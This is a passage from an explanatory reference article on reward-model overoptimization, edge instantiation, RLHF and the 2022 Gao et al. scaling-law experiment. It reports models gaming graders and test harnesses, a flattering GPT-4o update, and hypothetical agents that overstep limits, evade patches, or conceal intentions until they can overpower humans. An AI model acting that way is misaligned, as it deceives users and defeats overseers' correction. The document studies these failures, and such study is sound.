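# Edge Instantiation and Measured Reward-Model Overoptimization

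## What are a proxy reward, a reward model and optimization pressure?

Reward-model overoptimization appears when engineers train a language model to earn a high score from a second, learned model. The score keeps rising, but the real quality of the answers improves for a time and then falls. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a related danger called edge instantiation, in which a strong optimizer with a slightly wrong goal reaches an extreme solution that nobody wanted. Both ideas concern the gap between what people want and the substitute a machine maximizes.

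### Policies, rewards and Goodhart's law

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. On a site that recommends videos, the policy is the program that determines how likely each video is to be shown to a given visitor. The true reward is a score for what the designers actually want. Here, the owners presumably want visitors to see videos they will be glad to have watched. Server logs don't contain that score, so the engineers tune the policy to increase a proxy reward, which is something they can observe, such as clicks.

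This works for a while, because clips that people click on are generally better than clips that everyone ignores. With further optimization, the policy increasingly favors disappointing videos with lurid titles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, mention click-bait on YouTube as an example of optimizing a simple metric that only roughly tracks what its designers intend.

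The pattern is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The shorter, better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models, Lambert credits it to a 1996 essay by Hoskin on accountability.

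The adage is a rather weak prediction. Goodhart's own sentence is about a correlation that breaks, and if clicks merely stop tracking enjoyment, chasing more clicks achieves nothing but does no harm. Overoptimization, by contrast, is the range in which raising the proxy reward further lowers the true reward. Neither wording of the law is enough to predict which outcome to expect, how large the loss will be or how soon it will begin.

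Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on fresh examples. Because the problem is in the proxy, testing on held-out data with the same proxy will not reveal it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

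Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. People can judge answers, but they have to check them carefully, and a training run needs far more judgments than anyone could pay for. The solution described in OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* is to train a model to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the proxy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built around this idea. Its standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that predicts text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

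To build InstructGPT, OpenAI first hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, which produced a model that answers questions instead of merely continuing text. This model is the base policy, where optimization starts.

The researchers then drew several answers to the same prompt from their models and had the contractors rank them. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example of such a comparison, in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The contractor picks the first answer. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts this way.

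Next comes the reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons between outputs to predict which one a judge will prefer. Engineers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, so that it puts out a single number r for a whole answer instead of a guess at the next word. To turn two such numbers into a prediction they borrow a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

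P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log P over all the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it so that the base policy scores zero on average, and a positive score means an improvement over that policy.

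On ordinary outputs, a reward model is a surprisingly good proxy for human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested the larger one on summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on. It agreed with a human judge 66.5 percent of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. But the team also found systematic errors. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

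Another of their tests used a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The researchers added the question "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries. Their smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time, and their larger one did so about a quarter of the time. Such an error hardly matters while a policy rarely writes these endings, but it matters a great deal once training rewards the policy for finding them. The average rate of agreement on ordinary outputs does not reveal this problem.

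Some of a reward model's mistakes come from the people whose judgments it imitates. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy".

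The last step is to optimize the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step and needed no new human labels. Engineers can also collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and fit a new reward model, though most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the earlier, imitation-trained models.

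Left alone, this loop may carry the policy towards text unlike anything on which the reward model has trained, where its scores deserve little trust. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that they maximized was

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the base policy, and β a number that sets how much drift should cost. An answer that has become much likelier than it was at the start has to earn a correspondingly higher score.

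Optimizing a proxy does a lot of good before it does damage. For example, the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The harm can still reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that approved of nearly anything users said, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. According to Lambert, the update included a reward trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. Benchmark results looked good and ordinary testers liked the new version, though expert testers had warned that it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

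RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a language model. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the answer, for example to a mathematics problem. The check is also a proxy, and Lambert reports that models trained this way exploit graders and test harnesses without solving the task. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways the designers did not intend.

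### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it doesn't train the policy. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores each one with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The procedure behaves like a new policy that gives more probability to answers the reward model scores highly, and raising n raises the average score of the answers it keeps.

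Best-of-n sampling is crude and takes n times as much computation for every answer, but it is competitive with reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though OpenAI notes that making 64 attempts also let the system read many more websites.

Best-of-n sampling is especially useful for studying Goodhart's law because its mathematics is tractable. It can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

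### Measuring the pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard someone is maximizing a proxy. Counting training steps would be one way to measure it, but a step in one set-up may do far more than a step in another. Researchers mostly measure how far the policy has moved instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

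The KL divergence is an average over many answers from the optimized policy. Each answer contributes the natural logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If the policy has not changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero. If the base policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the optimized policy answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm.

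If you draw answers from the base policy and discard them until one falls in a chosen group, the KL divergence in nats is minus the natural logarithm of the group's probability, according to OpenAI's post. One nat therefore corresponds to accepting only answers from a group that makes up about 37 percent of what the base policy writes. Ten nats correspond to a group that turns up once in about 22,000 draws.

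For best-of-n sampling there is a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we rank everything the base policy might write from lowest score to highest and mark each answer's place with a number u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of new probability to old. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the highest of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula. The table applies it to four values of n, and the last column restates each result as a filter.

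| Draws per answer (n) | KL in nats | Square root of KL | A filter of the same strength keeps the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1 in 22,000 |

Taking the best of four answers applies mild pressure, about as much as sampling only from the better half of the base policy's answers. Taking the best of 60,000 is severe selection, though the unoptimized model could still have written the chosen answer. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, so best-of-n suits only small amounts of pressure. In OpenAI's work on summarization and similar tasks, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline.

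The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although several papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most produce the better output every time. The formula is too high when the same output can be drawn more than once. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for text so varied that the model almost never repeats an output, but the formula can be far too high for one-word answers.

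Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. In the yes-or-no example, moving the share of "yes" from 50 to 60 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it from 50 to 70 percent gives 0.082. Doubling the shift makes the KL about four times as large, so d about doubles.

KL and d can't be used to compare how strongly two different methods have optimized. Suppose the base policy opens one answer in a hundred with "Certainly!" and training makes it open every answer that way. That change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL, as much as picking the best of about 270 answers, without necessarily improving the substance of any answer. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without raising either the proxy or the true reward, whereas a small, well-aimed change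 can alter behavior greatly while adding little KL. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. The measure works well within one method, and they used it in their 2022 experiment to chart how true quality rises and falls.

Edge instantiation is a claim about what very strong optimization leads to, while the experiments measure what happens as optimization increases, up to about ten nats for best-of-n. Did the measured curves confirm the worry about edge instantiation, soften it, or change what it is about?

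## What did the theory of edge instantiation predict?

In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page he last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most goals people might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the possible outcomes and would strike people as weird. He calls such a goal a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. A flawed utility function is the same thing as a proxy reward. He adds that most simple repairs would fail, but he does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

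### Smiling faces

The idea grew out of an argument about a proposal that the scientist Bill Hibbard made in 2001. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. RLHF has much the same structure, with the reward model in place of the simple machines.

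Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy this goal. He wrote that the scheme would appear to work until the AI could physically replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that connected happiness with family life, food, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He compared such a mind to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich love for its mother. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restated his objection in the form that became famous, that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

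Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which one counts as a smile is a different problem. Suppose the training photographs show smiles, labeled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled negative. The concept "a smiling person" fits every label, and so does "anything shaped like a smile, down to the size of a molecule". The photographs favor neither concept, so the result depends on how the machine generalizes. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not help much, since a sufficiently powerful system could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

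Hibbard was surely right that a capable machine could see the difference. The remaining disagreement is about whether the machine's goal improves along with its understanding. Hibbard expected simple values to grow richer as the mind learned, as they do in a child. Yudkowsky assumed that the goal stays as early training left it. Yudkowsky's assumption fits a setup in which engineers train a reward model once and then optimize a policy against it for a long time, but less well if they keep collecting new judgments.

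The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider problem perverse instantiation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, explains the term as an AI doing what you ask when the easiest way to satisfy the request is unforeseen and destructive. An AI asked to make people smile, for example, may act directly on their facial muscles. Bostrom considers the objection that such a clever machine would know what we meant. He replies that it would, but that its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant.

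Yudkowsky classes edge instantiation as a special case of perverse instantiation, but he makes a stronger claim about it. He argues that a maximizer systematically tends toward the extreme readings of a vague request, whereas a machine that picked a reading at random might or might not surprise us.

### Why the best score lies at an edge

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell briefly explained this tendency. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

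For example, suppose a hospital has 100 units of money and spends x of them on operations and the rest on nursing patients afterwards. An official rewards the hospital for operations alone, so the proxy reward is x. Each unit moved from nursing to operations raises the proxy by one, whether the hospital already spends 20 units on operations or 99. A manager who maximizes the proxy therefore sets x = 100 and spends nothing on nursing.

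The loss in true value depends on what nursing does for the patients. In the third column of the table, nursing makes patients more comfortable but they recover without it, and the true value is √x + √(100 − x). In the last column, nobody recovers without nursing, and the true value is √(x(100 − x)). Both columns give the true value as a percentage of the best achievable.

| Spending on operations (x) | Proxy reward | True value if nursing adds comfort | True value if nursing is essential |
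|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 80 | 95% | 80% |
| 95 | 95 | 85% | 44% |
| 100 | 100 | 71% | 0% |

If the hospital begins at x = 20, pursuing the proxy does good until the halfway point and harm after that, which is the rise and fall of overoptimization. The proxy's maximum is at the same extreme in both cases, but the hospital loses 29 percent of the achievable value in one and all of it in the other, so knowing that the optimum is extreme isn't enough to know how bad the outcome is.

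Russell's claim needs the word "often" because the uncounted good suffers only when it competes with the counted one for a limited resource. If a separate charity paid for the nursing, cutting it would free no money for operations, and the manager would have no reason to cut it. Most things in the real world compete for money, time, energy or space, so this condition is usually met.

Including every good in the proxy does not necessarily help if one gets too little weight. Suppose the official adopts the proxy √x + 0.1√(100 − x), which gives nursing a tenth of its proper weight. Maximizing this proxy leaves nursing about 1 unit out of 100. If nursing is essential, the hospital achieves only about 20 percent of the possible value.

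Yudkowsky's example of tiny smiley faces follows the same logic. With a fixed amount of matter, halving the matter in each face doubles the number of faces. The goal of maximizing the number of smiles, regardless of size, therefore favors the smallest object that still counts as a smile.

### The cauldron and its failed repairs

Yudkowsky's other main example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to pour in about four buckets of water, and the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the designer wrote a goal whose score increases with the amount of water touching the cauldron's interior, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

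The designer might foresee this and try to prevent the flood by forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. Four ten-liter buckets weigh about 40 kilograms, so the agent could still do the job. But the limit covers only what the first agent moves itself. It can build other agents while staying under 50 kilograms, those agents can build more, and the workplace floods again.

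Another fix is to remove the reward for extra water. The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for choosing an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. A designer could try to make the agent satisfice by giving it a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The utility can't exceed 1, so pouring more than four buckets would seem pointless.

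The agent cannot be certain of the result, because a helper might malfunction or someone might remove some water. An agent that maximizes expected utility ranks its plans by their probability of success. Pouring in four buckets and shutting down might succeed with probability 0.999. Building more agents to refill the cauldron repeatedly might succeed with probability 0.9999, so the agent prefers that plan. In Bostrom's version, the agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips, and it always gains more by checking that there are ten than by stopping.

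The extra effort gains only 0.0009. If the designer had subtracted even 0.001 for a flood, the modest plan would have scored higher. But the designer would have to think of floods beforehand, along with everything else the agent could sacrifice for a slightly better chance.

Yudkowsky also considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Both plans pass, so the agent has no reason to prefer or reject the flood. The outcome then depends on the part of the system that proposes plans. If that part favors plans that take up little disk space, for example, and the flood is the shorter program, the agent may flood the room. It may also build a helper that does maximize utility, since that plan could also pass.

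This last argument is weaker than the one about probabilities, because it shows only that an extreme plan remains possible, not that it is likely. If plans came from a model trained to imitate people, most of them would presumably involve four buckets. Yudkowsky's case relies on his expectation that a complex agent, especially one that modifies itself, will contain at least one stage that pushes hard towards some extreme. He regards how to limit optimization reliably as an open problem.

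### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on human values being complex. If they were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be exactly what people wanted. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must find a utility function that captures it. Having a word for something can make it seem easier to define than it is. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, the wiki that also hosted Yudkowsky's page, gives the example of "poisonous", a single word that covers an extremely irregular set of molecules.

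A commenter on the reading group's post doubted this. He suggested that you could ask for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and saw no reason to suppose that a machine unable to understand that condition could understand "make 10 paperclips". The objection is good against a machine that tries to follow instructions in ordinary language, but weaker when programmers have to write the goal as a formula, because a formula for counting paperclips is far shorter than one for leaving the world undisturbed.

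The theory also assumes that intelligence doesn't bring human values with it, which Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the reading group quoted as a critic, asked why superintelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker meant this as reassurance, but he was accepting the orthogonality thesis. In the cauldron story, the agent floods the workplace while pursuing a dull goal that somebody gave it, without any ambition of its own.

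The search for solutions must also be strong and cover more possibilities than the designers can check. In tic-tac-toe they can check everything, so if they forbid playing in the center, they can be sure they haven't overlooked a nearly identical square. In chess they can't list all the good moves, but they can state exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need to keep patching the goal.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted most of this but questioned how much it mattered. He commented on the Arbital article that people were unlikely ever to build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He expected sensible researchers to work on other designs. The article's author replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced agents will, at some stage, maximize anything over a rich space of options.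 Reinforcement learning against a reward model does not use a hand-written goal, but it does push towards the maximum of a learned score, so Christiano's point removes only part of the concern.

### Five claims and what would count against them

Yudkowsky's page presents edge instantiation as a single problem. This reference divides it into the five claims below so that the evidence for and against each can be considered separately.

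1. Extremity: the maximum of the proxy lies at an extreme that people find strange.
2. Loss of value: little of what the designers wanted survives there.
3. Resistance to fixes: excluding one bad solution moves the maximum to another.
4. Late onset: weak systems look fine, and the trouble comes when a system gains more options or searches more widely.
5. Disastrous scale: for advanced agents the result is a disaster.

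If a strong optimizer kept returning ordinary solutions, that would cast doubt on the prediction that its solutions will be extreme. For instance, judges could compare the answer a reward model ranks highest out of 60,000 with the one it ranks highest out of 16. If they saw nothing odd about the answer from the larger sample, that would be some evidence against the prediction, though only for outputs that the base policy could already produce. A strange solution isn't necessarily a bad one, since engineers run searches partly to find designs they would never have thought of.

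The claim that value is lost should be tested by measuring the true reward at the highest proxy reward the optimizer can reach. A decline from the peak is not enough to establish the claim, because much of the intended value could survive, as it would if quality fell from 100 to 71 in the milder hospital case. The claim would fail if quality leveled off well above that of the base policy.

The theory predicted that the problem would resist fixes, a claim Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid the best-scoring plan, the next-best plan is often a close relative that just escapes the ban. In the article's example, an AI built to maximize human happiness at first tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As its abilities grow, giving people heroin becomes the best plan, so the programmers subtract 100 points for it. The AI then turns to cocaine, and later to a new drug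 that is not on any list. When the programmers ban all forcible drugging by the AI, it builds a separate machine to give people heroin, then pays humans to do it, then runs advertisements for the drug. After each ban, the AI returns to harmless work until it becomes more capable. Eventually the programmers can no longer edit its goal, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

The story is invented, and a real case would have to come from a system that nobody had scripted. One comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests Eurisko as an example. Eurisko was a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval war game. The organizers' rule changes acted as patches, and several times Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

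A simple patch that kept working as a system became much more capable would count against this claim. So would a system that learned the purpose behind a few bans and avoided cases nobody had listed. The post on learning patches discusses whether a machine trained on enough sample bans could infer very different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. An elaborate remedy that took years to develop would not refute the claim, because Yudkowsky says only that most naive attempts will fail.

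The theory predicts late onset because a machine gains options as it becomes more capable. In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a programmer considers a small set of policies, finds that the highest-scoring one is also beneficial, and concludes that a maximizer will choose it. But the machine searches a larger set, which includes the beneficial policy and may also include others that score higher. While the machine is weak, its best option may well be the one the programmer had in mind, so its good behavior at that stage is no guide to what it will do with more options. Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares it to sampling from barrels, where samples from one barrel guarantee nothing about another, although they can be informative if the barrels are similar.

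Yudkowsky also gave a different reason for late onset in the 2003 exchange with Hibbard. He wrote that the AI might behave well for as long as it calculated that it could not win a fight with humans. Such deliberate concealment would require a machine that models its overseers and plans around them, which a shortage of options does not. Evidence against one mechanism may therefore not be evidence against the other.

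The prediction of late onset would look wrong if the damage appeared early and grew steadily with optimization pressure, so that engineers could use measurements on small systems to correctly predict the behavior of large ones and stop in time. A long period of good behavior followed by a sudden change after an increase in capability would support the prediction.

The prediction that the harm would be disastrous is the hardest to test, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. Indirect evidence could still weaken it, for example if the harm from agents with wide powers and flawed goals leveled off at a modest loss. This might happen if the things they neglect are not essential or do not compete for the same resources. Formal models can also be used to show when a small error in the goal leads to catastrophic performance, meaning much worse than if no agent had been deployed.

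### Is the theory hard to test?

Yudkowsky warned that mistakes of this type might not appear at all in the early stages of an AI, or might appear in a mild form that seemed easy to patch. People who favored what he called an "empirical first" methodology would then falsely believe they had learned to handle the problem.

The warning could well be correct, but it makes the theory compatible with both a clean early record and a record of small failures that engineers quickly fixed. A critic who thinks edge instantiation is a minor nuisance would predict the same two records, so observing either one should not change anyone's mind.

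Yudkowsky also does not say how capable a system must be to count as advanced, so a defender of the theory can always reply that the systems tested so far were too weak. Three of the page's statements about what follows from the theory still contain the placeholder "insert probability bar", where he evidently meant to show how likely he thought they were.

Parts of the theory can still be tested. Extremity and loss of value concern what happens when an optimizer pushes hard on an imperfect proxy, and researchers can set this up on a small scale if they have an independent measure of true quality. Resistance to fixes and late onset both involve a change in capability. To test them, researchers can patch a failure in one system, then give the system more options or a stronger optimizer and see whether the failure returns in a slightly different form. If simple patches usually kept working,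 Yudkowsky's warning could not be used to defend the claim that failures resist fixes, because the warning depends on patches failing when systems become stronger.

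## What did the 2022 scaling-law experiment measure?

In October 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published an experiment on whether hard optimization destroys value. Testing this requires a measure of true quality that researchers can consult thousands of times. Human judges are too slow and expensive for that, so a large reward model took their place. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, optimized language models against the small ones, and then used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved. The models were of the GPT-3 generation and are now obsolete, but the experiment still matters because it turned overoptimization into a curve that researchers could measure and, within limits, predict.

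### Why a model replaced the judges

Suppose judges prefer the optimized policy's answers to the base policy's 52 percent of the time. Telling that apart from an even split takes roughly 2,500 comparisons at minimum, which gives a standard error of one percentage point. A study of eight reward models at ten levels of optimization pressure would therefore need about 200,000 comparisons.

Best-of-n sampling requires even more true rewards. Gao and colleagues estimated quality at every n up to some maximum by reusing one large batch of answers, a method from the WebGPT project. For example, a batch of four answers contains six possible pairs when n = 2. The answer with the highest proxy reward wins three of them, the runner-up two, the next one and the last none. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the four true rewards, with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. This is much less noisy than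 drawing pairs at random, but it requires a true reward for nearly every answer in the batch, and for n = 60,000 the batch must hold at least 60,000 answers to each prompt.

They therefore treated the output of one fixed model as the truth. This gold reward model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters, and its score is the gold reward. The proxies were all smaller. Coste and colleagues, who reused the method in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), explain that the difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture.

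In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues distinguished a reward model's own errors from errors in its data, which arise, for instance, when an answer merely looks good to the person judging it. The experiment can show harm from the reward model's own errors but not from misleading labels, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. They acknowledge in their summary that the part left out "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of giving an AI the right goal.

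In the version published at a 2023 conference, Gao and colleagues also caution that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. One likely reason is that similar networks make some of the same mistakes, so when both overrate an answer, the experiment records an improvement.

### The design

All the models used the GPT-3 architecture. The base policies had learned to imitate the human-written answers from the InstructGPT project. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

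To make training data for the proxies, Gao and colleagues had a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts and always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. The labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those from any group of contractors. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, by contrast, a judge would pick the better of two answers only 52.5 percent of the time if their gold rewards were 0.1 apart. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random according to these probabilities, but the results were noisier.

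The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two even smaller ones did hardly better than chance, and the researchers dropped them.

They then optimized the policies against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning by PPO. In all but one set of runs, they left out the usual penalty for drifting from the base policy. They tracked the KL divergence during reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they calculated it from n with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound, so the real divergences may be slightly smaller than the published ones.

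They also scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. Since the base policy averages zero, a gold reward of 0.5 means the answers score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the base policy's.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

In every setting they observed the same broad pattern, with gold reward rising at first and later falling. To describe it, Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that gives the gold reward R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They settled on one for each method:

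R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β are numbers fitted to the measurements, and they depend on the method and on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty, for which researchers often use the same letter.)

Dividing both sides of each formula by d gives R/d, the average gain per unit of distance. In best-of-n sampling, R/d starts at α and falls by β for every further unit of d. In reinforcement learning, it falls by β log 2 each time d doubles, so the decline slows as d grows. The α term describes how much optimizing the proxy helps, and the β term describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Gao and colleagues link the two terms to different kinds of Goodhart effect.

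The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, and it reaches zero at

d = α/2β

Substituting this back gives a peak height of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. Because KL is the square of d, the KL there is four times its value at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

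d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is β times the peak distance. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, at d = exp(α/β). This distance is e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, and the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. These ratios are the same for all values of α and β. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its entire peak gain, while reinforcement learning has lost only 39 percent.

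For best-of-n, the maximum gold score is α²/4β, which occurs at distance α/2β. A caption in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 in both formulas. These values are illustrative, not fitted, and the two methods had different coefficients in the experiment.

| Distance d | KL (nats) | R, best-of-n | R, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
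| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | **0.50** | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −0.98 | **1.36** |
| 4 | 16 | −4.00 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | −19.9 | 0 |

With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at 1 nat, when it picks the best of about six answers. By 4 nats, when it picks the best of about 150, it has lost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 nats and is back to the base policy's level at 54.6.

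The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small d, because log d falls without limit as d approaches zero, which implies infinitely steep improvement at the start of training. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but this version was substantially worse at predicting results at greater distances. They also tried a power law, R = d(α − βd^γ), with a third fitted number γ. With γ = 1 this is the best-of-n formula. For reinforcement learning the best fits had γ close to zero, where a power law behaves almost exactly like a logarithm, so they kept the simpler logarithmic formula.

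They chose both formulas by trial and error, based on fit, and did not derive them from a theory of why reward models fail. So it matters how well the formulas predict data that wasn't used to choose them.

### A prediction made in advance

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula fitted the new data well. They rightly call this an advance prediction, which is rare in research that fits curves to training runs.

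The test was less severe than the jump in n suggests, because sixty times as many draws increase d by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16. A smooth curve that fits well up to 2.43 is unlikely to be far off at 3.16, though the test would have revealed a sudden collapse in quality.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and checked how well it extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose its form.

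Neither formula works for the proxy reward. Both methods' proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line didn't fit the best-of-n scores well, and the fitted curves for both methods systematically underestimated how high the proxy reward would go. This makes the results hard to use as a warning system, because engineers on an ordinary project can see the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which the formulas reliably describe.

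### Larger reward models and more data

The experiment fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. As the proxy grew, the coefficients changed smoothly, by roughly equal amounts for each tenfold increase in size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use one value of α for every proxy and let only β vary.

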